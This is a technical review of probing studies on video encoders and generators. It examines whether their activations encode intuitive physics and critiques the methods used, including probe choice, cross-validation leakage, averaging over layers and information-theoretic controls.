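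The probe is also doubtful. Its accuracy was 69.8% at layer 0 and 70.1% at layer 5, a difference of about one clip in the 288 that appear to have been used for cross-validation. By contrast, Joseph and colleagues found accuracy near 50% in early layers.

Alam's treatment of matched clips may explain the difference. The cross-validation balanced the labels but apparently did not keep matched clips together. If an impossible clip is in the training set, the matching possible clip has almost the same hidden state, so an overfitted probe will tend to classify the possible clip as impossible too. Accuracy can then fall below 50%. Alam reports that probes sometimes learned the reversed direction, and corrected this by flipping any probe that scored below 50% on validation clips. Flipping turns an accuracy of 30% into 70%, and random guessing on 72 clips would average about 55% after flipping. Keeping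 matched clips together and not flipping the probes would show whether any signal remains to steer.

Repeated probing found only two or three dimensions here, compared with about 20 in the Joseph study. Alam uses this to explain why one direction is enough. But a probe that starts at 70% accuracy has less to lose before it reaches chance, and Alam trained this one on 216 clips, so the lower count may be weak evidence about VideoMAE.

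Alam also reports an angle of 90.0° between the physics and motion probes, and 85.0° between the physics probe and a random vector. We would expect an angle near 90° between two unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions. A random vector has the same distribution of angles with any fixed vector, so the 85.0° angle does not support Alam's interpretation that the physics vector has meaningful structure.

### Surprise as a test of the model's output

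Researchers could use a surprise score to measure the effect of an intervention on V-JEPA 2 with IntPhys. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes this score for the original V-JEPA. It compares the features the model predicts for a clip's future with the features of what actually happens. In *Rethinking JEPA*, a retrained large V-JEPA 2 scored 96.9% on IntPhys by this method. A researcher could edit a hidden state along the encoding direction for "impossible" and check whether the surprise score changes, without relying on a probe to measure the effect.

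Joseph and colleagues used surprise differently, training a new predictor on each layer of V-JEPA 2-L. Features from the middle layers worked best, but those from layer 0 also did well, although a linear probe on that layer had failed. The new predictor could evidently compute much of what the early layers lacked, so the experiment shows which features are useful to a trained predictor rather than which ones V-JEPA 2's own predictor uses.

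A model's surprise can also depend on something other than whether an event is possible. Hristov and colleagues rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform, which must stop it, or a gap, which it must fall through. In each case they showed the ball both stopping at platform height and continuing to fall, so two of the four combinations were impossible. The largest V-JEPA 2 had a higher average prediction error for stopping in both cases, so it was less surprised when the ball passed through the solid platform than when it landed on it. A change in surprise after an edit could therefore mean that the edit altered the expected motion without affecting any representation of what is possible. Running the edit on all four combinations would distinguish these explanations.

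## Video generators against video encoders on the same physics tests

Researchers train encoders such as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE for their features, whereas any useful features in a video generator's hidden states are a by-product of training it to produce clips. Two studies from June 2026 probed both kinds of model for whether an event is physically possible, and ranked them in opposite orders. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes averaged 81.27% accuracy on a generator, WAN-1.3B, and 71.36% on V-JEPA 2. *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) found that a generator, LTX-Video, fell behind every version of V-JEPA when the probes could use attention.

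### Running a generator backwards

An encoder takes a real clip as input, but a generator makes its own, which has no label. Esmati and colleagues therefore ran a generator's sampler in reverse to get its hidden states for labelled clips.

They tested WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. All three work on a latent, a compressed version of the clip that a separate autoencoder computes. At each time t, the generator's transformer takes the latent Z and outputs a velocity v, which gives the direction and speed at which Z should change. Generation starts from noise at t = 0 and repeats the step

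Z_next = Z + Δt · v(Z, t)

until it reaches a clean latent at t = 1. An exact reversal would need the velocity at the earlier point, which is the point we are trying to find. Esmati and colleagues use the velocity at the current point instead:

Z_previous ≈ Z − Δt · v(Z, t)

Suppose Z is a single number and v(Z, t) = Z. Starting from 1, two steps of 0.5 lead to 1.5 and then 2.25. The approximate reversal goes from 2.25 to 1.125 and then to 0.56, so it misses the starting point by 0.44. Ten steps of 0.1 lead from 1 to 2.59 and back to 0.90, an error of 0.10. Esmati and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step size.

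They used 100 steps and recorded the output of every transformer block (layer) halfway, at t = 0.5. They averaged each block's tokens into one vector and trained a linear probe on it.

A simpler method is to add random noise to the clean latent. Esmati and colleagues object that this takes the latent off the path the generator would follow to produce that clip. As evidence, they report that with 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still regenerated the clip with a mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57. They conclude that the physical information depends on following the exact trajectory.

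The experiment shows that a rough reversal spoils the probe's input, but it doesn't test whether random noise does too. Generators of this kind are trained on clips with random noise added, so such inputs resemble their training data. Esmati and colleagues also cite a study by Tang and colleagues, who added noise directly and found similar physics cues in CogVideoX-2B.

Reversal also gives the generator more computation than the encoder. The halfway latent takes 50 passes through the network to produce, whereas V-JEPA 2 processes a clip once. Those passes could have added information about plausibility to the latent before the recorded pass began, which a probe on the halfway latent would test. The generators' first two blocks usually had the lowest accuracy, so the latent probably contains little information about plausibility that a linear probe can read.

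Esmati and colleagues probed the clean latent and got 50%, which is chance. They infer that the transformer constructs the signal itself. But they averaged the tokens of each block, and Ghorbani (2026) points out in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* that a latent averaged over time stays the same when its frames are rearranged. Esmati and colleagues also report no results for an untrained transformer, so their results don't show how much of the improvement over the latent came from training.

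### Averaging over blocks

The 81.27% and 71.36% figures are averages over all of a model's blocks. Averaging lowers the score of a model whose early layers can't yet separate the clips, and Joseph and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 was near chance on IntPhys for about the first third of its layers.

The table shows the effect with invented numbers.

| Model | Early layers | Other layers | Average |
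|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 24 layers | 8 at 50% | 16 at 86% | 74.0% |
| Generator, 30 blocks | 2 at 55% | 28 at 82% | 80.2% |

The generator's average score is six points higher than the encoder's, but most of the encoder's layers are better for detecting impossible events.

The same arithmetic applies to the real averages. If the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers were at chance, the remaining layers averaged (71.36 − 50/3)/(2/3) = 82.0%. If the first two of WAN's 30 blocks were at chance, the other 28 averaged 83.5%. On these assumptions, the encoder's larger share of layers at chance accounts for most of the ten-point gap between the two averages.

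An average over blocks measures how much of a network's depth encodes plausibility linearly. Comparing each network's best layer, chosen on validation clips, would show whether the information becomes linearly accessible anywhere. WAN's best block reached 88.90%. Joseph and colleagues found about 85–95% in V-JEPA 2's later layers on IntPhys, so the two models' best layers might score about the same, though the two studies split their clips differently.

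The probes' training settings could also favour one model. Esmati and colleagues trained every probe for 50 passes through the data with the same learning rate, and they don't mention rescaling the hidden states. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If one model's hidden states are twice as large as another's, the same step changes its probe's output about twice as much. The same schedule can therefore fit one model's probes well but leave another's undertrained.

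Esmati and colleagues also noticed that accuracy fell as the generators' hidden states got wider, from 1,536 dimensions in WAN to 1,920 in CogVideoX and 2,048 in LTX. They suggest that a narrow network has to prioritize scene structure over fine texture, but they call the trend only suggestive. With three models, a steady rise or fall would appear by chance one time in three. Overfitting could also produce the trend, because a wider hidden state gives the probes more weights to fit, and the IntPhys probes had only about 216 training clips. The trend didn't hold on IntPhys2, where LTX, the widest of the three, did best.

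The same study includes a test that doesn't depend on plausibility labels. In simulated clips of a thrown ball, linear probes on each generator's best block recovered the ball's starting position with an R² of at least 0.99. For starting velocity, R² was 0.88 for WAN and at least 0.99 for the other two, about the same as for V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. The generators' features therefore look comparable to the encoders' on this test, which required perception but not prediction because the probes used features from the whole flight.

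### Scenes of four and minimal pairs

Esmati and colleagues used IntPhys and InfLevel, a benchmark of matched clips with violations of gravity, solidity and continuity. Punzo and colleagues used two newer benchmarks with stricter scoring.

IntPhys2 has photorealistic scenes, moving cameras and more complicated occlusions than IntPhys. Each scene consists of two possible clips and two impossible ones. A probe passes a scene only if it gives both possible clips higher plausibility scores than both impossible clips. Suppose the possible clips score 0.8 and 0.6, and the impossible ones 0.7 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the four clips correctly, but it fails the scene because 0.7 is higher than 0.6.

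A probe that ranks the four clips at random is equally likely to put any of the six possible pairs in the top two places. Only one pair is correct, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%.

Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) contains pairs of similar clips with the same question and opposite answers. The encoders don't take text input, so Punzo and colleagues kept only the 4,943 pairs whose question asks whether an event is plausible, and turned the answers into labels. A pair counts as correct only if the probe classifies both clips correctly, so guessing independently on each clip gives an average pair score of 25%. If the clips look so similar that the probe always gives both the same answer, it gets one right in each pair, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair score is 0.

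The two studies' test clips overlap. According to *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, another version of the study by Punzo and colleagues, 2,729 of the MVP pairs come from InfLevel and 172 from IntPhys. Together, these make up 59% of the pairs, so differences in the test clips alone probably don't explain the opposite rankings.

### The ranking changes with the probe

Punzo and colleagues trained linear, MLP and attentive probes at four depths of each model. The linear and MLP probes took the average of all the tokens as input. For LTX-Video (13 billion parameters), they also tried ten noise levels. The table gives the best pair scores on MVP and the best scene scores on IntPhys2, in per cent.

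| Model | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, MLP | IntPhys2, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.7 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 56.9 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.3 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 41.2 | 56.9 | 58.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.9 | 70.8 | 93.7 | 35.3 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| VideoMAE | 37.5 | 64.4 | 92.0 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 58.8 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 38.6 | 66.1 | 91.1 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 15.7 |
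| LTX-Video | 50.0 | 69.2 | 84.3 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 47.1 |

On MVP, LTX-Video ranks first of the six models with a linear probe, fourth with an MLP probe and last with an attentive probe. The order also reverses in the other version of the study, where LTX-Video leads V-JEPA 2 by 50.2 to 47.9 with linear probes but trails it by 83.0 to 94.4 with attentive probes.

LTX-Video's 2.6-point lead with the linear probe may not be real. The MVP test set has about 989 pairs, so each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. LTX-Video's score is also the best of 40 combinations of depth and noise level, while each encoder's is the best of four depths. If all the combinations were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 40 would be on average 2.2 sampling errors above the true value, and the best of four 1.0 above. If Punzo and colleagues picked the combinations by test score, this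 difference could account for up to 1.8 points of the lead. Selection can't explain the result with the attentive probe, where LTX-Video had the same advantage and still scored nine points below V-JEPA 2.

The IntPhys2 scores are much less certain because they come from only 51 scenes, which gives a sampling error of about 7 points. With attentive probes, V-JEPA 2 leads LTX-Video by six scenes. VideoMAE-v2's score of 15.7 is about chance, and Punzo and colleagues attribute it at least partly to undertraining, since a longer run doubled it to 31.4. V-JEPA 2 scores 18 points higher with an attentive probe than with a linear one in one version of the study, and 37 points higher in the other.

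The two research groups got similar results with linear probes. In Esmati and colleagues' tests on IntPhys2, every model scored roughly 55–68% on single clips, and the generators did about as well as the encoders. In the Punzo study, the encoders scored 57–59% on single clips and LTX-Video scored 62%. Results were weaker still in *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues, 2026), where linear classifiers trained on each layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 stayed near chance on IntPhys2. The same method detected camera motion with an average AUC above 0.9, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the failure.

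The conflict is therefore mostly about attentive probes, which Esmati and colleagues did not use. Punzo and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's lead to its training objective, but acknowledge that the models also differ in size, age and training set-up. The V-JEPA models also received larger frames (384 × 384 pixels) than the others (224 × 224). LTX-Video's autoencoder compresses the clip before the transformer processes it, so an attentive probe has far fewer tokens to compare.

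### How much of the work a probe should do

On MVP, V-JEPA 2 scored 93% with an attentive probe and 47% with a linear probe. Some of that difference may come from what the attentive probe itself learned rather than from V-JEPA 2's representations. Language researchers have proposed several ways to address this.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how well a probe can learn an arbitrary rule. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

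selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear probe gets 70% on the real task and 52% on the control, while an attentive probe gets 94% and 90%. The attentive probe is more accurate, but its selectivity (the gap between the two scores) is 4 points, compared with 18 for the linear probe, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

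*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches. After each batch, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next batch. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. The total is therefore low only if the probe predicts well after training on few examples.

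For example, 800 yes-or-no labels can be encoded in batches of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first batch takes 1 bit per label because no probe exists yet.

| Probe | Bits per label, by batch | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Learns quickly | 1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 100 + 30 + 40 + 80 = 250 |
| Learns slowly | 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 100 + 90 + 120 + 80 = 390 |

Both probes predict the last batch equally well, so their final accuracy may be the same. The probe with the shorter code extracted the concept more easily.

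Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the strongest probe available. If Y is the label and H the hidden state, the information that H carries about Y satisfies

I(Y; H) ≥ entropy of Y − cross-entropy of the probe

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information that the representation H carries about the label, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. Balanced yes-or-no labels have an entropy of 1 bit, so a linear probe's cross-entropy of 0.85 bits means that H carries at least 0.15 bits about the label. If an attentive probe reaches 0.2 bits, H must carry at least 0.8 bits, most of which the linear probe failed to extract.

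By this argument, LTX-Video's pair score of 84.3 shows that its hidden states carry much more information about plausibility than its linear score suggested. Each score is only a lower bound on that information, so the pair score doesn't show that LTX-Video's hidden states carry less of it than V-JEPA 2's. The original clips contain all of it anyway. Comparing the two models' scores shows how easily a particular probe can learn the task from each model's hidden states with a particular number of clips.

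Punzo and colleagues trained the attentive probe on few clips for its size, 604 for IntPhys2 and about 5,900 for MVP. Its attention layers have about 24 million weights if they are as wide as V-JEPA 2's hidden states, while the linear probe has about 1,400 weights. The attentive probe has more weights to fit from the same clips when the model is wider, so it can be harder to train on wider models.

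Punzo and colleagues don't report the obvious baselines, an attentive probe trained on an untrained encoder or on features of separate frames, but their comparison between depths partly replaces them. With the same kind of MLP probe on the same MVP clips, V-JEPA's pair score rose from 59.5 at a quarter of its depth to 87.3 at the last layer. The encoder must have made plausibility easier to extract between those layers. But the score at a quarter of the depth was already more than twice chance, and without an untrained encoder we can't tell how much of that score came from the encoder's training.

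### Shuffled frames and random labels

Punzo and colleagues also tested whether the probes relied on the order of events. They kept the trained probes fixed and changed the test clips, either by shuffling the frames or by repeating one random frame throughout. They report the resulting changes in score as percentages of the original score. The table converts the attentive-probe results on MVP back to pair scores.

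| Model | Original | Shuffled | One frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 94.0 | 72.1 | 10.6 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 93.3 | 64.4 | 21.5 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 93.7 | 78.6 | 27.4 |
| VideoMAE | 92.0 | 69.8 | 16.5 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 91.1 | 56.7 | 14.7 |
| LTX-Video | 84.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

One frame is not enough for any of the models, which rules out a static shortcut such as the colour of the background. But the encoders still do well with shuffled frames, which means much of what their probes detect doesn't depend on order. For instance, if an object vanishes halfway through a clip, half of the frames lack it in any order.

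LTX-Video's score of 3.4 on shuffled video is far below the 25 expected from independent guesses, so a loss of information about plausibility can't explain it alone. The probe must have given the same answer to both clips in almost every pair, or else reversed the right answers. Shuffled video is unlike anything the generator or its probe trained on, and it may push every hidden state to the same side of the probe's boundary. The drop therefore doesn't show that LTX-Video relies on frame order more than V-JEPA does. Training new probes on shuffled clips would show how much information remains.

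V-JEPA's attentive probe scored 56.9 on IntPhys2 both with and without shuffling. Punzo and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the probe had learned dataset biases or unordered appearance features. With only 51 scenes, the exact match may be partly luck, but it still gives good reason to doubt that this probe tracks how an event unfolds.

The other version of the study adds a control with random labels, in which pair scores fell below 1/4. We would expect this from a probe that has learned nothing useful and tends to give similar clips the same answer, so the control shows that such a probe doesn't score well.

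However, this is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's. In their control, words in the test set keep the random labels they had in training, so a probe with enough capacity can do well by memorising them. If each clip gets its own random label, even a large probe can't use what it memorises on new clips. This matters for MVP because Punzo and colleagues kept the two clips of a pair together but don't say whether different pairs with the same set-up could fall on both sides of the split. If they could, a large probe could recognise the set-up and recall the answer. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's control would give all clips with the same objects and background one random label, shared across the training and test sets.

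### Adding noise to one block at a time

Esmati and colleagues went beyond decoding and tried to find which blocks influence the physics of a generated video. For WAN they used 180 possible scenes, and proceeded as follows:

1. Regenerate a possible clip from the noise that the reversed sampler recovered. This is the baseline video.
2. Generate it again from the same noise, but add random noise to the output of one block at every denoising step. The added noise has half the standard deviation of each token's own features.
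3. Run the sampler backwards from each of the two videos, and apply the trained plausibility probe to the hidden states.
4. Compute the probe's surprise, which is its score for "impossible" minus its score for "possible", and subtract the baseline's surprise from that of the altered video.

In WAN, adding noise to blocks 0 to 8 raised surprise most, although probes decoded plausibility best at block 22. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the network establishes physical structure in early blocks, but that linear probes can decode this structure only in later ones.

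This improves on the steering experiments with V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE in one respect, because the edit changes a finished video. But a probe still scores that video. Noise in an early block passes through every later block and may blur or distort the whole picture. The probe was trained on clips without such distortion, so it could respond to the distortion even if every object moves normally.

Because the experiment uses possible scenes, surprise would probably rise even if the noise didn't make the events less physical. Suppose the probe's surprise is −4 for an ordinary possible clip and 0 for a video too damaged to provide any evidence. The measured shift is then +4, although no object has vanished or passed through a wall. Repeating the experiment with impossible scenes would help show whether the noise only destroys the probe's evidence or makes the events themselves less physical. In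 the first case, surprise should fall from a positive value towards 0; in the second, it should stay high.

Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may bias the measurement and that the interventions give only partial causal evidence. Measuring the generated video directly would avoid the probe. For example, researchers could add noise to different blocks, at strengths that reduce picture quality by the same amount, and count how often a tracked object disappears or changes shape. Noise in a block that matters specifically for physics should cause more of these violations than noise in other blocks.

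## Whether a model's activations know more than its output shows

Generated videos often break the laws of physics, yet probes can find physical information in the hidden states (activations) of the networks that generate them. In the title of their study, Esmati and colleagues say that video diffusion models "know more than they show". If a network's activations represent the physics correctly even when its video does not, researchers could read the activations to catch a bad video early, or edit them to correct it.

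### The evidence from video generators

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* provides the most detailed evidence. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues probed three generators for quantities supplied by a physics simulator. They rendered 200 clips each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball in flight under varying gravity. They added random noise to each clip's latent, then ran the network once on the noisy latent and a clean first frame. Ridge probes predicted the simulator's values from the hidden states averaged over the tokens around the object. The baseline was the same kind of probe on the noisy latent and the first frame.

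When signal and noise were equally strong, the probe on Wan 2.1 recovered gravity with an R² of 0.92, against 0.27 for the baseline. At the highest noise level the baseline was at chance, but probes could already read the rolling ball's speed and direction from the hidden states of Wan and CogVideoX-1.5. The probes for these two models also worked on new backgrounds, shapes and camera angles. With their outputs rescaled using ten clips from each new scene, they reached a median R² of 0.88 and 0.91, down from 0.98 in the original scenes. Open-Sora's probes fell to 0.30. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the networks construct physical information that their input does not carry.

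Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, trained linear probes on CogVideoX-2B's activations to predict whether people had judged a video physically plausible. The probes reached an AUC of up to 0.638, compared with 0.537 for the noisy latent, and a somewhat larger probe reached 0.684. The researchers then generated four videos at a time, dropped the two that the larger probe rated lowest partway through, and dropped one more later. This scored 0.515 on a physics benchmark, the same as finishing all four videos and picking the best, and took 37% less time.

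Dropping videos at random would save about as much time, so the probe is useful only if it improves quality. Random dropping scored 0.490. Keeping one of four videos at random is equivalent to generating one, so the unmodified model should score about the same. Tang and colleagues give 0.370 for it and attribute much of the difference to sampling several videos. The 0.370 was previously published and may reflect a different set-up, so 0.490 is the better baseline. Selecting videos with the probe improved on that by 0.025 over 160 prompts. On the larger CogVideoX-5B, selection gained 0.002.

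### A network cannot add information to its input

No layer can hold more information than the network's input, which limits what "construct" can mean here. The general rule is the data-processing inequality. For any label y, and any b that a network computes from a,

I(y; b) ≤ I(y; a)

The hidden states in the Kneifl study depend only on the noisy latent, the first frame and an empty prompt, so any information they contain about the ball's direction must come from those inputs. At the highest noise level, either the baseline failed to extract the direction from the input, or the probe on the hidden states obtained it from another source.

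The information could also have come from the choice of tokens to average, which was based on the simulator's record of the ball's position. A hidden state can encode where on the screen its token lies, so an average along the ball's true path could reveal the path even if the network had computed nothing about the ball. Kneifl and colleagues tested this by averaging tokens along the path's mirror image. This average still contained some information about direction, but substantially less than the average over tokens on the ball.

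The same leak could help a probe predict gravity, because stronger gravity leaves the ball lower. At the end of a clip, after T = 3.375 seconds, the ball's height is z + vT − gT²/2. With the ranges that Kneifl and colleagues used, gravity g contributes about 0.039 square metres to the variance of this height, the launch speed v contributes 0.034 and the starting height z contributes 0.001. The height in the last frame alone would predict gravity with an R² of 0.039/0.074 = 0.53. Averaging over every token removes the leak, and the score for gravity in Wan drops from 0.92 to 0.13. But the ball covers only 1–2% of the tokens, so averaging also dilutes its signal, and we can't tell from either score how much the network computed.

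The baseline for gravity was also weak. It averaged the latent over the ball's patches and over all frames, which for Wan leaves 32 numbers, compared with 5,120 for the hidden states. An average over frames doesn't show how the ball's height changed. But the clean latent decodes into the video, and anyone who tracked the ball could calculate gravity.

These results also don't establish the claim about hidden knowledge. The simulated clips obeyed physics, so the experiment doesn't show a network encoding the right motion while generating the wrong one. Successfully steering the ball's direction doesn't show this either, because if editing the encoded direction changes how the generated ball rolls, then the encoded direction affects the output.

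### Information that a readout can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that, unlike mutual information, can grow as a network processes its input. Let V be a family of readouts, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about Y after the best readout in V has received X is

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | X)]

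and the usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty when the readout receives nothing. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original text, but almost none that a reader can use before decrypting it.

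The colour of an Othello disc is a small example of the same thing. It is the product of s (whether the disc is mine or yours) and t (whose turn it is). If all four combinations of s and t are equally common, a linear probe can use 0 bits of the information about colour in (s, t). Once a layer computes the product, the probe can use 1 bit. The mutual information between the representation and the colour is 1 bit both before and after.

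So a probe can do better on the hidden states than on the input, or on the output, without the hidden states containing anything extra. In these terms, the quantity that *Conditional probing* measures for a hidden state a and a baseline B is

I_V(a → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, a)

Subtracting one probe's score from another's can miss information that a adds to B. Suppose that y = p + q, where p and q are independent and have equal variance, and that B contains only p and a contains only q. Each alone gives an R² of 0.5, so the difference is 0. Together they give an R² of 1, so a adds 0.5.

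### Reading the model's own estimate

Ghorbani chose the model's own output as the baseline. At every denoising step, a diffusion model's prediction gives an estimate x̂ of the finished, noise-free sample. MDM, which turns a sentence into six seconds of human movement, predicts x̂ directly from its last layer. MotionDiffuse does the same task but predicts the noise ε̂, and subtracting it from the noisy input x gives

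x̂ = (x − √(1 − ᾱ) ε̂) / √ᾱ

where ᾱ is the share of the signal's variance that remains at that step. For MDM, with hidden states a and text prompt u, the data-processing inequality gives

I(y; x̂) ≤ I(y; a, x) ≤ I(y; x, u)

For MotionDiffuse, the middle term also includes u. The estimate therefore can't hold information that the hidden states and these inputs all lack. In this sense a diffusion model always "knows" at least as much as it shows. The useful question is whether a layer adds anything that an equally flexible readout can't get from the estimate:

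gain = score(estimate + layer) − score(estimate)

Human movement suits this test because a program can calculate the physics exactly from the positions of the joints. Ghorbani used three labels:

- Balance is the distance from the edge of the area under the feet to the point c + v/ω, where c and v are the horizontal position and velocity of the body's centre of mass. Here ω = √(g/h), with h the height of the centre of mass. The distance is positive if the point lies inside the area.
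- Flight means that no foot touches the ground.
- The fall rate comes from fitting a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² to the height of the centre of mass during a jump. It equals −2a₂ and should be 9.81 metres per second squared.

Ghorbani ran MotionDiffuse and two versions of MDM, one with 50 denoising steps and one with 1,000, on 250 prompts. Four samples per prompt for each of three random seeds gave 6,000 motions from MDM and 3,000 from MotionDiffuse. Since few of these contained jumps, Ghorbani added about 245 jump prompts. The readouts had to predict the physics of the finished motion from a single denoising step partway through generation, and were tested on prompts not used in training.

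Each readout was the better of a ridge probe and an MLP probe, chosen on validation prompts. The readout of the estimate also used physical quantities calculated from the estimated joints, such as the balance of the unfinished motion. The combined readout could leave out the layer if that worked better on the validation prompts. The table gives results a fifth of the way through denoising, as AUC for flight and R² for the rest. The fall-rate rows use the jump prompts.

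| Label and model | Estimate, linear | Layer, linear | Estimate, tuned | Layer, tuned | Both, tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, MDM 50-step | 0.767 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| Balance, MotionDiffuse | 0.583 | 0.620 | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 | 0.000 |
| Flight, MDM 50-step | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 | −0.004 |
| Fall rate, MDM 50-step | 0.183 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | 0.077 |
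| Fall rate, MDM 1,000-step | 0.035 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 | 0.076 |
| Fall rate, MotionDiffuse | 0.213 | 0.326 | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 | 0.025 |

With linear probes, MDM's layer appears to contain more information about balance than the estimate does, but with tuned readouts the estimate predicts balance better and adding the layer doesn't help. Conditioning on the estimate can't by itself explain this change. A readout given both inputs can always ignore the estimate, so the true gain from adding the layer is never smaller than the layer's lead over the estimate. The lead disappeared because the better readout extracted more information from the estimate. Part of the improvement came from the calculated physical quantities, without which the estimate scored 0.869. These quantities are fixed functions of the estimate, so it is fair to count them as information in the model's output.

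For balance and flight, the gain was at most 0.01 on all three models. To check that the method could detect a gain that small, Ghorbani ran a positive control, mixing the errors of the estimate's readout with noise and adding the result to the layer along a random direction. For balance, a planted signal worth only 0.005 in R² produced a measured gain of 0.013, so a similar real signal would probably have shown up. For flight, the AUC was already near its maximum, so even a signal four times as large barely changed it. A score that compares only samples of the same prompt at the same moment did detect the planted signal, and on that score the layer without the planted signal added nothing. The planted signal was linear, however, so the control doesn't rule out information that the layer encodes nonlinearly.

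The fall rate of jumps is the exception. For readouts that minimise squared error, the gain in R² converts to usable information as

½ ln[(1 − R²_estimate) / (1 − R²_both)]

which for the 50-step model is ½ ln(0.649/0.572) = 0.063 nats, or 0.09 bits. The estimate already showed the body in the air in 92% of the relevant frames, so the layer was not merely revealing when the jump happens. Adding the prompt's text embedding didn't reduce the gain either. The gain fell to 0.043 at 40% of denoising and below 0.02 by 60%. On MotionDiffuse it disappeared in one of two repeat fits. MDM's layers therefore do seem to predict how fast a jump will fall before the estimate shows it, but the effect is small and temporary.

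These labels describe the motion the model produced, whether or not it was realistic. If a body floats in that motion, a hidden state that encoded the correct fall rate would count as a wrong prediction. Ghorbani's test therefore shows whether the output can be predicted from the layers. A network could still represent correct physics that never reaches the output.

### When too little data reverses the result

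In Ghorbani's pilot study, which had 52 training prompts and 12 test prompts, the balance calculated directly from the estimate predicted the final balance better than the best linear layer probe did (R² of 0.832 compared with 0.814). The later linear comparison on the full data gave the opposite ranking, with an R² of 0.838 for the layer probe and 0.783 for the calculated balance.

The calculated balance is a single number, so fitting it takes very little data. The layer probe has 512 inputs and kept improving as Ghorbani added training prompts:

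| Training prompts | Calculated balance | Linear layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | about 0.78 | 0.553 |
| 52 | about 0.78 | 0.744 |
| 100 | about 0.78 | 0.798 |
| about 200 | about 0.78 | 0.838 |

For the same model, results from 52 prompts suggest that more can be read from its output than from its layers, while results from 100 suggest the reverse. The tuned readouts also depended on the number of prompts. The estimate's lead over the layer for balance shrank from 0.060 at 100 prompts to 0.026 at 200, so the layer's readout might catch up with much more data. The gain from adding the layer to the estimate was steadier and stayed within 0.003 of zero at every number of prompts tested.

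### Plausibility in the clean latent

Esmati and colleagues had inferred from a chance-level result on the clean latent that the transformer constructs the plausibility signal. Ghorbani also re-tested that result, using Wan 2.1's latents for 360 IntPhys clips, which form 90 scenarios with two possible and two impossible versions each. Pairwise accuracy is the share of same-scenario possible-impossible pairs for which the readout scores the possible clip higher.

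| Readout of the clean latent | Single clips | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over time and space | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| Every frame, on a 4 × 4 grid | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| The same, with signed changes between frames | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Only the size of the changes on the grid | 61.8% | 77.9% |

Averaging over time can't be the whole problem, because linear readouts fail even when they keep every frame. To see why in a simplified case, suppose one number for each of four frames records whether an object is present in a region, and a linear readout gives these numbers weights w₁ to w₄. Let A = w₁ + w₂ and B = w₃ + w₄.

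| Clip | Frames | Linear score | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible, object stays | 1, 1, 1, 1 | A + B | 0, 0, 0 |
| Possible, no object | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Impossible, object vanishes | 1, 1, 0, 0 | A | 0, 1, 0 |
| Impossible, object appears | 0, 0, 1, 1 | B | 0, 1, 0 |

Subtracting each impossible clip's score from each possible clip's gives four differences, B, A, −A and −B. Exactly two of these are positive unless A or B is zero, so every linear readout gets 50% of the pairs right. A clip is impossible when the object's presence before and after doesn't match, which is the same kind of combination as the colour of an Othello disc. The signed change between frames doesn't help because it is still linear, but its absolute value separates the possible clips from the impossible ones.

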